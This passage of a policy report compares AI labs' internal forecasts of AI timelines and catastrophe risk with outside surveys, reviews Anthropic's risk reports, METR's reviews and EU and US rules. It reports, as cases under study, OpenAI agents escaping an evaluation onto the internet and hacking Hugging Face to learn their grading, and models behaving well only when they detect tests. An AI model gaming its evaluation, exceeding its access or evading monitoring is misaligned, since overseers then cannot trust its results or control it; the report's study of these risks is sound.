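| As given (12) | 16 | 14 | 13 |
| Doubled (24) | 27 | 24 | 22 |
| Tripled (36) | 36 | 32 | 30 |

Doubling the lab's estimated wait and cutting the outsiders' by a third brings both to 24 months, a reasonable central case. The chosen corrections produce this agreement, so it should not make anyone more confident. Both corrections are also guesses. If each could be wrong by a typical factor of 1.5, independently of the other, the error of the combined estimate rises from 0.67 to 0.74.

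The result is a median at the end of 2028, with an 80% range from autumn 2027 to early 2032. The chance that the AI researcher arrives is 17% within a year and 71% within three. The one-year chance would have been 33% with the uncorrected figures and 12% if only the lab's figures were corrected. Those differences matter more than the shift in the median to an official deciding whether safeguards must be ready by next December.

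The calculation assumes that the AI researcher will eventually be built and that nobody deliberately slows development. If the user thinks there is a 10% chance that the present approach stalls for decades, the median rises only from 24 to 27 months, but the 80% range no longer has a meaningful upper end. The user can state the chance of a stall separately, and also the chance of a deliberate slowdown, since a government may be among those deciding whether to slow development.

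The table also shows where better evidence would help most. Tripling the lab's figure moves the answer by 17 to 20 months, while halving the outside figure moves it by three to six. A lab that wants outsiders to accept its date should therefore publish its past dated predictions, including how many months each one took and which are still outstanding. Even ten such predictions would be more useful for choosing the right multiplier than another survey of outside experts.

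## Applying the method to the risk of catastrophe

People who misjudge the date of an AI milestone usually find out within a few years, but forecasts of human extinction can't be corrected this way, and even survival to the end of the century would barely test them. Suppose someone trusts two groups equally, one of which gives AI a 3% chance of causing extinction by 2100 and the other 0.4%. If humanity survives to 2100, she should favour the lower figure by only 51 to 49, because both groups thought survival very likely.

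The internal and external estimates also barely overlap. Labs describe in words the risk from their own current models, while outside groups give numbers for AI anywhere in the world, mostly over the rest of the century. Little agreed science connects the two. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI would try to undermine human control, and that training may just teach models to do well on the alignment tests that companies report. She thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even for the next few months.

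### What outsiders estimate

The best-known outside figures come from the 2022 tournament, which defined extinction as a world population below 5,000. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that the median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median domain expert put it at 3%. In spring 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues put a similar question to a group of sceptics and a group of people concerned about AI, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. AI Impacts asked AI researchers a similar question in October 2023 but set no deadline.

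| Who answered | Event caused by AI | By | Median or community figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 2100 | 0.38% |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 2100 | 3% |
| Sceptical group, 2023 | Extinction or permanent collapse | 2100 | 0.12% |
| Concerned group, 2023 | Extinction or permanent collapse | 2100 | 20% |
| Metaculus users, 2023 | Roughly, over 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | 15% |
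| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No deadline | 5% |

The plain average of the tournament's two medians is 1.7%, and averaging their log-odds gives 1.1%. The choice of rule matters much more for the 2023 groups, where the plain average of 0.12% and 20% is 10% and the log-odds average is 1.7%. The plain average is normally safer when figures are more than tenfold apart, but neither average means much here. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 people for each group because the two groups disagreed with each other, so any equal-weight average reflects the decision to recruit equal numbers.

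These answers are also at least three years old. The tournament ended before ChatGPT's release. According to Astral Codex Ten, Metaculus users' estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe rose from 6% in summer 2022 to 15% a year later. If the tournament's superforecasters had raised their estimate by the same factor, it would have reached about 5%. But when the Forecasting Research Institute went back to a few of the participants in May 2023, most did not want to change their answers. Because the 1.1% figure summarizes what two groups thought in 2022, nobody should present it as what outsiders think today, and a government that needs a current figure should commission a new round.

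### Eight weeks of argument

Some of the disagreement might have arisen because the tournament gave people too little time to think about AI. Rosenberg and colleagues tested this by having the sceptical and concerned groups spend eight weeks on the topic. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were all domain experts, recruited through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and through the wider effective altruism community.

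The participants read background material, argued online and on video calls, and learned to summarise each other's arguments well, but their estimates hardly converged. The sceptics went from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group from 25% to 20%. The sceptics had little to do with the concerned group's drop, since three of the six people who lowered their estimates cited increased attention to AI risk from policymakers and the public after GPT-4 came out.

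The researchers also asked both groups to look for "cruxes", questions that would mostly resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. In a typical pairing of a sceptic with a concerned participant, their estimates were 22.7 percentage points apart. The participants' own forecasts implied that learning the answer would, on average, narrow that gap by about 5%, to 21.5 points.

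An informative question can still leave someone's estimate close to where it started. Rosenberg and colleagues describe a sceptic who puts the risk at 1% and thinks there is a 20% chance that the answer to some question will be yes. A yes would raise her estimate to 3.4%, and a no would lower it to 0.4%. That question would be among the more useful in the study, but even a yes would leave her far below the concerned group.

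However, the percentage-point gap is a poor measure of how much the groups could learn. Suppose both see evidence that is five times as likely if AI is heading for catastrophe as if it is not, and both interpret it correctly. The sceptics should move from 0.12% to 0.6% and the concerned group from 20% to 56%. The gap would grow from 20 points to 55, although both groups had learned the same thing and the difference in their log-odds had not changed. To reach the concerned group's initial 20%, the sceptics would need evidence about 200 times as likely if AI is heading for catastrophe as if it is not, and no single test result is likely to be that strong.

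The two groups agreed on more than their headline figures suggest. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. The sceptics put the chance of at least one very bad outcome in the next thousand years at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. The list of such outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the population and a collapse in well-being. But the groups differed widely on timing, with the concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future at 2045 and the sceptics' at 2450.

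A lab that wants to change the sceptics' minds would therefore gain little by proving that human-level AI is possible this century. The sceptics said they distrusted long theoretical arguments and would respond to real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour. Some such demonstrations have since occurred. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, describe how hundreds of OpenAI's agents got onto the internet during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to find out how the evaluation graded them. Much of the AI safety community saw this as a crisis for alignment, the effort to make AI pursue the goals its developers intend. Kapoor and Narayanan argue for a position between that view and the cybersecurity community's. The incident also doesn't meet the crux about an AI copying itself and avoiding shutdown. People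 who disagree about AI risk can disagree just as much about what an incident demonstrates, unless they agree beforehand on what would count as evidence.

### What a lab's words could mean

Anthropic has rated the risk of its models acting against people's interests several times. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called it "very low, but not fully negligible" for the models in use in summer 2025. The company's February 2026 risk report rated it "very low", and the August report "low", according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. The risk seems to have risen, but these ratings don't show whether it rose by 10% or tenfold.

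The August report's structure is slightly more useful to a reader. Anthropic gives four arguments for its claim that unknown severe pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". Experience with earlier models and the company's alignment assessment of the current ones each suggest that such misalignment is "unlikely". Experiments with deliberately bad training processes and a review of the training actually used each suggest that it is "somewhat unlikely".

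None of the four arguments reaches "very unlikely" alone, so the conclusion depends on how independent they are. Suppose "unlikely" means 15%, "somewhat unlikely" means 35%, and someone with no evidence would say 50%. If the four arguments are independent, adding their log-odds gives an estimate of 0.9%, which fits the company's phrase. If they all rest on the same evidence, the estimate is no lower than 15%. The truth is presumably in between. One limitation Anthropic lists is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and a model that behaves well only when it notices a test could undermine several of the arguments at once.

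Anthropic also thinks that its safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if this misalignment exists. If that means 60%, the chance that the misalignment exists and the safeguards fail to contain it is between 0.4% and 6%. The chance of a catastrophe should be lower, because a misaligned model may never try to cause one or may lack the ability. Anthropic's wording still leaves a fifteenfold range, which it could narrow by saying how far it thinks the arguments overlap.

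METR's October review of this part of the report reached the same rating for a different reason. Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

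The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, without the wider access that METR had for its study of research speed, so their agreement adds less than a separate investigation would. Their criticisms probably deserve more weight than their agreement, since Anthropic chose the evidence and had an incentive to make it persuasive.

How long a low risk rating stays valid depends on why it is low. Suppose a catastrophe requires a model that is capable enough (2%), dangerously misaligned (10%) and able to get past the safeguards (50%). Multiplying these invented figures gives a risk of 0.1%. If the next model has a 40% chance of being capable enough and nothing else changes, the risk rises to 2%. An assessment that relies on limited capabilities therefore needs repeating for every release, though one that relies on well-tested safeguards could still hold for a new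 model.

A lab's "low" also cannot be averaged with an outside figure for the century. If the outside risk of 1.1% were spread evenly over the 74 years to 2100, knowing for certain that every AI in the world would be safe for the next year would reduce it by only 0.015 percentage points. A regulator deciding whether a model can stay on the market needs the lab's estimate and the review, while one deciding how much to spend on safety research over decades needs the outside estimate.

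### Personal estimates from people in the labs

Current and former AI company researchers often give much higher numbers than any company report implies. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote that he was quite positive about the alignment of current models and very worried about future ones. He has since put the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. The tournament experts' 3% would be less than a third of that even if all of it fell within the same decade. Geoffrey Irving gives 50%, with no stated deadline, and Marcus Williams gives 70% within three years if nobody regulates or slows AI.

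One person can also give different estimates. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes Geoffrey Hinton, formerly of Google, as saying that if he were advising governments, he would put the chance of AI wiping out humanity in the next 20 years at 10%. In April 2024 he said he thought the existential risk was more than 50%. Some of the difference may be because the second figure covers a longer or unstated period. He may also have had one figure for official use and another for his own opinion, and an official who quotes him should find out which one she is using.

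Bensinger and colleagues published the quotations for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction. An organisation with that view has reason to collect alarming estimates from prominent people, and so do journalists. Researchers who think the risk is 1% rarely announce it.

This can badly distort the average of published estimates. Suppose a tenth of a lab's researchers put the risk at 50% and the rest put it at 1%, and the worried researchers are ten times as likely to publish their estimates. The average inside the lab is 5.9%, but the average of the published estimates is 27%. People who leave a lab over safety add to the effect, because they are free to speak and have a reason to.

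Despite this selection, a researcher who has seen unreleased models misbehave may have good grounds for an estimate of 10%, and the right response is to ask what she saw. But a list of selected quotations isn't a survey of what insiders think. A lab could run such a survey by anonymously asking all its technical staff for the probability of the same defined event by the same date and publishing the whole distribution, though this would still measure only the views of people who chose to work there.

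### Whether to defer to superforecasters

Superforecasters' low estimates matter to anyone who would rather not act on the labs' internal warnings. The argument for deferring to superforecasters starts from their competence on questions with a historical record. Astral Codex Ten calculates that past plagues imply about a 20% chance of a catastrophic natural pandemic by 2100. The tournament's superforecasters said 4% and the experts said 8%, and both answers look reasonable given modern medicine. The two groups disagreed most about events that had never happened, such as engineered pandemics, global nuclear war and AI catastrophe.

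That pattern shows that superforecasters can adjust a base rate sensibly, but the dispute over AI catastrophe is about which base rate to use. The sceptics in the 2023 study started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often meant extinction for less intelligent ones, such as large mammals on most continents. A good record of forecasting elections and bond yields gives little reason to trust someone's choice between those two starting points.

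Critics often object that the superforecasters knew too little about AI. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster in the tournament who was more worried than most, thought that many of his colleagues saw recent progress as hype. One doubted that an AI could understand causality. The organisers had spread the discussion over 59 questions, and McCluskey couldn't get people to look closely at the ones he thought decisive. But he didn't notice anyone with substantial machine learning expertise among the experts he met either, so his account also weakens the case for the experts' 3% estimate. Ignorance also poorly explains the 2023 result, since the sceptics still estimated the risk at 0.12% after spending a median of 80 hours on the subject.

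The tournament superforecasters' record on AI progress is a better reason for doubt. They underestimated several benchmark results, and their median forecast for the cost of the most expensive AI training run by 2024 was $35 million, but a 2023 leak put the cost of training GPT-4 at $63 million. Someone who expects AI to develop slowly will probably also underestimate the danger.

But slow timelines explain only part of the gap. After the tournament, the organisers asked superforecasters for the risk of extinction if AGI exists by 2070, and their median rose from 0.38% to 1%. In log-odds, that closes less than half the gap to the experts' 3%, and the experts' figure would presumably rise too under the same assumption. Even if a lab convinced every superforecaster that AGI is close, they would still put the risk at around 1%. The remaining disagreement is about whether AI will want to harm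 people, whether it could kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

Those are separate questions. Superforecasters' view of society's response deserves considerable weight, but they have no special insight into what goals a training process produces. AI researchers have more insight into that, though Cotra's point about the lack of settled measurements applies to them too.

Consistency is another reason to defer to the superforecasters. Most people who reject their figure would like the public to trust experts on vaccines, and it seems hypocritical to demand deference from others and refuse it oneself. Partly for this reason, *The Extinction Tournament* lowers its estimate of extinction risk from 33% to between 20% and 25%. It goes no further, partly because the arguments that McCluskey reported seemed weak. It also notes that the tournament's experts and superforecasters each declined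 to defer to the other group.

The superforecasters' estimate seems worth including at a moderate weight, but it should not cap everyone else's. Relying on it alone would require a confidence in their starting point that their record can't justify. The size of the disagreement may matter less in practice than it appears to, because many of the sceptics regarded their own figures as worryingly high. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought that policy should be the same whether the chance of most of humanity dying was 1% or 25%.

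### Splitting the question for an engineered epidemic

A lab's private evidence is most useful when the disagreement is about what AI can do. Biological risk is a worked example, and an epidemic is also much closer to experts' experience than extinction is. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a study in which 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 leading generalist forecasters estimated the risk that people would, by accident or on purpose, cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people.

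The median expert put the risk at 0.3% for the year. The researchers then asked how it would change if AI passed various tests by early 2026. If AI matched the best of several teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting laboratory experiments, the median rose to 1.5%. Some other abilities had effects of similar size. The generalist forecasters gave similar answers to the experts, whereas experts and superforecasters had disagreed about the risk of extinction.

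Most participants in both groups expected AI to reach the virologists' level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. The 0.3% baseline therefore rested on a belief about AI that was already out of date. The experts had forecast a risk several times higher if AI reached that level, so an official who wanted the outside view should have quoted that conditional forecast instead of the baseline.

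Suppose now that a lab's private tests concern another of these abilities, one that the experts also associated with a yearly risk of 1.5%. The tests suggest a 70% chance that its newest model has it. Taking the lab's estimate for the capability and the experts' for the consequences gives

0.7 × 1.5% + 0.3 × 0.3% = 1.1%

The formula's 0.3% risk for a model without the ability is slightly too high, because the experts' baseline already allowed some chance that AI would have the ability. If they put that chance at 10%, their estimate of the risk without it must have been about 0.17%, since 0.1 × 1.5% + 0.9 × 0.17% ≈ 0.3%. With 0.17% in the formula, the combined figure still rounds to 1.1%.

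The 1.5% may no longer hold, because the experts were imagining a future they thought distant and may have pictured AI that was better at everything, including planning and acquiring materials. If a model passes the test but remains weak elsewhere, the true risk is lower than they said. If it passes and can also guide a novice through laboratory work, the risk may be higher. The lab has evidence on which case is closer to the truth, and the experts need to see it before anyone relies on their figure.

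A model that only the lab's staff can use adds much less risk than one available to millions of people, even if both get the same test score. The experts' answer also depended on the safeguards they assumed.

| Experts' yearly risk if AI has the ability | Lab says 50% likely | Lab says 70% likely | Lab says 90% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| 1.5% | 0.9% | 1.1% | 1.4% |
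| 3% | 1.7% | 2.2% | 2.7% |

Doubling the conditional risk nearly doubles the answer, while moving the lab's estimate from 70% to 90% raises it by about a fifth. More testing inside the lab would therefore help less than showing the experts the existing results and asking them again. Waiting to see whether such an epidemic occurs would help least. The chance of a year without one is 99.7% at the baseline risk and 98.5% at the higher risk, so several years without one would barely distinguish the two.

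The study's most encouraging findings concern safeguards. When the researchers asked the experts to assume that AI had enabled half of all non-experts to synthesise influenza virus, the median estimate of yearly risk rose to 1.25%. Under the same assumption, it fell to 0.4% if AI companies kept their leading models' weights private and took measures against jailbreaking (tricks that get a model to ignore its rules), and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. These measures removed about nine tenths of the increase. If they worked equally well in the worked case, the risk would fall from 1.1% to about 0.4%.

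A single lab can't deliver that reduction. It controls its own weights and its defences against jailbreaking, but only governments can require screening, and a rival that releases a comparable model openly would undo part of the benefit. The forecast also holds only if the defences work. If they removed only half of the increase, the risk would be about 0.7%. Outsiders have little basis for judging a lab's filters, and the lab may not know how reliable they are either. Anthropic disclosed in its August report that the classifiers it uses to catch dangerous requests had an eleven-month gap that it had not noticed earlier, and its rating for known chemical and biological weapons got worse as a result.

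## Acting on the result and setting rules for the next estimate

An official can often decide what to do without knowing the exact probability of an accident. She needs to know whether it is high enough to justify a particular precaution. Suppose the precaution costs 1 (a billion euros, say) and would remove a fifth of the expected loss from an accident that would cost 200. If the accident has probability p, the precaution saves p × 0.2 × 200, or 40p, on average. It therefore pays when p exceeds 1/40, or 2.5%. For a cost C, a loss L and a fraction e of the loss removed, the break-even probability is

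p = C / (eL)

If a lab puts the risk at 4% and a panel puts it at 10%, both figures are above the 2.5% threshold, so the official can act without reconciling them. The same is true of some disputes about extinction. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.38% and experts put it at 3%. A precaution that cost 1 unit and prevented a fifth of a loss of 2,000 units would break even at a risk of 0.25%, so both groups should support it.

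Whether to act depends as much on e, the share of the loss the precaution removes, as on p, the probability of the loss. If the precaution removed only a twentieth of the loss of 200, the break-even probability would be 10%. A lab and a government that agree about the risk can still disagree about whether to act, so they should also compare their estimates of how well the precaution works.

### When to pay for better evidence

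The lab's 2% and the panel's 10% from the earlier example fall on either side of 2.5%, so the disagreement now matters. Suppose the official thinks the two figures are equally likely to be right, so her own estimate is 6%. For precautions of different costs, the table shows the most she should pay to find out which figure is right.

| Cost of the precaution | Break-even probability | Best choice at 6% | Most the evidence is worth |
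|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.25% | Act | 0 |
| 1 | 2.5% | Act | 0.1 |
| 2 | 5% | Act | 0.6 |
| 3 | 7.5% | Don't act | 0.5 |
| 5 | 12.5% | Don't act | 0 |

Evidence is valuable only if it could change the decision, and it is most valuable when the break-even probability is close to the official's own estimate. If the precaution costs 1, the worst result of acting needlessly is a net loss of 0.2, which would happen half the time. Avoiding that loss would save her 0.1 on average, so she should buy evidence only if it costs less than that.

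At 6%, the precaution has an expected net gain of 1.4. If that gain builds up evenly over a year, waiting three months for evidence loses 0.35, which is more than the evidence is worth. The official should start the precaution and drop it later if the evidence is reassuring, unless stopping would be expensive.

### Leaning toward the higher estimate

Missing a catastrophe is much worse than taking an unnecessary precaution, and the break-even formula already allows for that difference, which is why a risk of only 2.5% is enough to justify acting. People often give the same difference as a reason to act on the higher of two estimates, but doing so would count it twice.

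Unequal losses also affect the choice of a date. Suppose a lab has to choose when its safeguards for automated AI research will be ready, and each month of being late is nine times as bad as each month of being early. Expected loss is lowest if the lab aims for the date by which there is a 1/(1 + 9), or 10%, chance that the AI has arrived. The corrected forecast for a superhuman AI researcher had a median at the end of 2028, but its 10% date was in autumn 2027, so a lab using that forecast should plan to have its safeguards ready by then. If being late were only three times as bad, the lab should aim for the 25% date, around March 2028.

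A rule of always acting on the highest estimate lets the most alarmed source decide. The more people an official asks, the higher the highest answer will be. Suppose the true risk is 1% and the forecasters make independent errors with a typical size of 1 in log-odds. The highest of ten forecasts will typically be about 4.5%, and the highest of a hundred about 11%. The rule also rewards exaggeration. Always acting on the lowest estimate has the same faults in reverse, and the lowest estimate will often be the lab's.

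It is better to account for the unequal harms of overreacting and underreacting once, in the loss function, and then use the combined probability without adjusting it. Raising the probability as well counts the same caution twice. A single high estimate can still justify a small, reversible step, such as limiting a model to vetted customers for a month, while its source explains the evidence.

A safety margin is a more disciplined form of caution. Companies can sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI as a way to comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code requires signatories to add a margin when they judge whether a risk is acceptable, and to allow for the past accuracy of similar assessments when they set it. The Code doesn't specify the margin's size. One possible margin is a factor of five, because the Space Shuttle's true risk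 before the Challenger flight was about five times what a detailed assessment would have given. A lab using that factor would treat an assessed risk of 0.5% as 2.5%. One case from another industry is weak evidence for the number, but critics can at least argue about it openly.

### The lab and the official

The main danger for a lab is that it will move its threshold after seeing its own test results. Before testing begins, it should write down the break-even probability and what it will do if its estimate falls above or below it. The Code helps because it requires signatories to tell regulators which foreseeable conditions would undermine their case for releasing a model, and to update their report if one occurs. Signatories can also meet the Code's rule on responsibility partly by giving risk monitoring to an executive who doesn't run research or products.

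An official sees only the report that the lab chose to finish. Suppose a lab runs four equally good analyses of a risk that is really 2.5%, with independent errors of the usual size (1 in log-odds), and publishes the lowest estimate. It will typically report about 0.9%, even if each analysis was honest. The official should ask for a list of every analysis the lab began, including those it abandoned.

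Signatories of the Code must keep records of the key decisions in their risk assessments and hand them over on request. For each relevant model evaluation, they must also supply at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs. Random selection makes it harder to show only favorable examples, but five will usually miss a rare failure. If a model misbehaves in 5% of runs, there is a 77% chance that none of the five examples shows it. The EU's AI Office, which receives these reports, can ask for more examples.

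Access is useful only if the official has staff who can interpret the information. When the Code appeared in 2025, the experts who had chaired its drafting warned that nobody at the AI Office was assigned to follow frontier developments and work out what they meant. They recommended a foresight unit with strong technical staff, and about 100 people for the office's AI safety unit.

### What current rules require

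The Code's forecasting rule is directly relevant to reconciling internal and external estimates. Each signatory sorts the main risks into tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that its models have not reached. It must then estimate when it will have a model beyond the highest tier reached so far. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, but must explain its assumptions and uncertainties.

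For this estimate, a company may use "aggregate forecasts, surveys, and other estimates produced with other providers". It is unclear whether "produced with other providers" applies to the whole list, in which case the clause mentions only forecasts that AI companies make together, or only to "other estimates", in which case any survey or forecasting platform qualifies. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which offers companies sample text, follows the wider reading and refers to estimates "produced internally or externally". That reading seems more sensible, because the Code elsewhere suggests expert panels, surveys and trend forecasts as sources of background information.

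On either reading, a company can ignore outside forecasts. If it uses them, the clause doesn't require it to publish the outside figure or explain why its own differs. A forecast that several labs made together would also be a weak check, since the labs have similar incentives and follow the same benchmarks.

METR's sample text requires more detail than the Code does. The company fills in the dates by which it sees a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of exceeding its current tier, then gives its justification, assumptions and sources of uncertainty. METR doesn't present the document as an ideal framework, but the three dates are useful because a company's safeguards may depend on the 10% date, which can't be worked out from a median alone.

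The Code is less strict about the risk itself. Signatories must estimate the probability and severity of harm, but they can do so in words. One of the Code's examples is "probability: unlikely", which an official can't use in the break-even formula.

The rules on access are stronger. The AI Office gets each company's full safety framework within five business days of its approval. It also gets a full report on each model by the time the model goes on the market, unless national security law requires redactions. A company acting in good faith can deliver the report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version. Companies must usually update the reports on their most capable models every six months. The public gets a summary at most, and the company can remove sensitive commercial information from it.

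The United States has a voluntary accord, which SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed with the White House in September 2026. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). The companies agreed on dates in December:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
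| End of 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| End of 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
| End of 2026 | Publish a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for those controls |
| End of January 2027 | Try to have independent board members check that it is keeping to the accord |

Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no binding deadline. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls should ensure that models don't get into computer systems in unexpected ways. None of the five commitments mentions a forecast or a probability. The companies also hire their own auditors, whereas the Code defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial dependence on the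 company. An auditor that earned most of its income from a single lab would not meet that definition, though one with many clients might.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover models that a company uses but has not released. They require developers of the most advanced models to plan for the risks of internal use and to report their safeguards and the remaining risk, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use*, by the policy research institute IAPS. Rules that apply only at release would miss the internal use that comes before it. Anthropic, for example, used Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. IAPS proposes a single report format that would satisfy both states and the EU Code. METR added a section on internal-use reports to its example framework in November 2025. A lab could include its forecasts in the same report with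 little extra work.

### Access and redaction

METR's terms with companies show how access can improve. When Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed part of Anthropic's August report, the company could veto their text, but they expected later reviews to have different terms. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that in October, Anthropic gave METR's researchers the same access to its internal systems that employees have. For its November assessment, METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, so readers can at least see what kind of evidence is missing and which conclusions need it.

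In its pilot with four companies, METR wrote each one a private report. The companies decided which non-public evidence could appear in the public version but had no editorial control. This division is reasonable because it lets a company protect a trade secret without softening the reviewers' conclusions. METR wants the whole industry to adopt periodic outside assessments of the risks from internal AI use. In a July 2026 post, it also outlined the access that investigators would need after an AI agent acts against people's intentions.

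METR has also proposed several levels of disclosure, according to PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*. A company could share sensitive information with government bodies, outside researchers or a trusted intermediary without publishing it. METR acknowledges that disclosure could leak information to competitors and might discourage companies from looking for risks. Sharing information with a government that keeps it confidential reduces the leaks but does little about the incentive not to look. A regulator could counter that incentive by requiring certain tests and treating a missing result as a bad one.

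### A routine for the next estimate

A lab can keep a register of its forecasts and give the regulator a copy. Here is an invented entry.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Will any of our models cause a serious accident, as the register defines it, during 2027? |
| First internal forecast | 2% (median of 40 staff, 11 January) |
| Outside forecast | 10% (from the panel that the lab named a year earlier) |
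| Final forecast | 4% (25 January) |
| Reason for the difference | Private tests of the monitors, which the lab thinks divide the odds by 2.7 |
| What would change it | A dangerous action in live use that the monitors miss |
| Scoring | 31 December 2027, with related test questions every quarter |
| Full evidence open to | The regulator and one named reviewer |

The final forecast is above 2.5%, so the precaution pays even though the lab is less worried than the panel.

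Staff should enter their first forecast before they look at the outside one, because averaging can't remove errors that one group has copied from another. This order also helps later reviewers, as the readers' initial forecasts did in the study of US intelligence reports. The staff's forecasts still won't be fully independent, since many staff will already know the best-known outside figures. A lab could game the rule by entering an extreme first figure to make the final one look moderate, or by repeating the exercise until it got an answer it liked. Scoring both the first and final forecasts discourages extreme first figures. If the lab deposits each round's forecasts with an outside body on the day the round closes, it will find it hard to discard a round it dislikes.

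The next two items require the lab to start from the outside figure and account for any difference. The planning fallacy supports this, as do the advice experiments in which most people would have been more accurate if they had averaged. Suppose a lab lowers an outside figure of 10% to 4%. The odds of an accident go from 1:9 to 1:24, so to justify the change, the lab's private test results must be about 2.7 times as likely if there will be no accident as if there will be one. A reviewer who has seen the tests can judge whether the evidence is that strong. A lab could get around this requirement by picking a convenient outside figure. Published medians for an AI catastrophe by 2100 run from 0.12% to 20%, although they don't all describe the same event. A lab should therefore name its outside source a year ahead and, if it switches, report the old source's figure alongside the new one.

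Publishing both forecasts as numbers makes it harder for a lab to tell the public something firmer than it believes. The best evidence for this rule is Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2", which left out the doubts in the private version. Brinsa treats the gap between the two versions as more important than the speed-up itself. But if a high forecast brings penalties, staff will learn to forecast low. Under the Code, a company that reports a serious incident does not admit wrongdoing by doing so. A similar rule for forecasts would partly solve the problem, because a high forecast could trigger a review without counting as an offence. If a forecast would reveal commercial plans, the lab can give it to the regulator immediately and publish it a year later.

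A lab has to score its forecasts on a fixed schedule, or it will tend to do so after a good year. Serious accidents are too rare to score, so the register also needs many short-term questions, such as whether a safeguard will fail a planned test. Suppose a lab gives each of 40 unwelcome results a 5% chance, so it expects two. If its forecasts are right and the results are independent, five or more will occur only about 5% of the time. If the true chance of each is 15%, five or more will occur 74% of the time. A few dozen questions can therefore show that a lab understates the chance of problems threefold, but not whether its estimate for a catastrophe is right.

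A lab can improve its Brier score by adding easy questions. If it scores 0.20 on 40 hard questions and adds 60 whose answers are practically certain, its average falls to 0.08. The regulator should choose at least half of the questions and compare the lab with outside forecasters on the same ones, so that easy questions help both equally. Someone outside the lab should also decide how each question resolves. Nobody outside OpenAI did this for its research-intern goal.

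The last item in the register names the people who may see the redacted evidence. The main support for including it is METR's high-access work on Anthropic, which changed the views of forecasters whom the company's own statements had not persuaded. A lab could still invite a sympathetic reviewer, or keep awkward findings out of its documents so that there is nothing to redact. The European Commission's Code partly addresses this by requiring companies to publish their criteria for choosing the evaluators who test models already on the market. Companies also can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay the evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days. A regulator could go further by choosing the reviewer itself and asking the reviewer to list everything they requested but did not receive.
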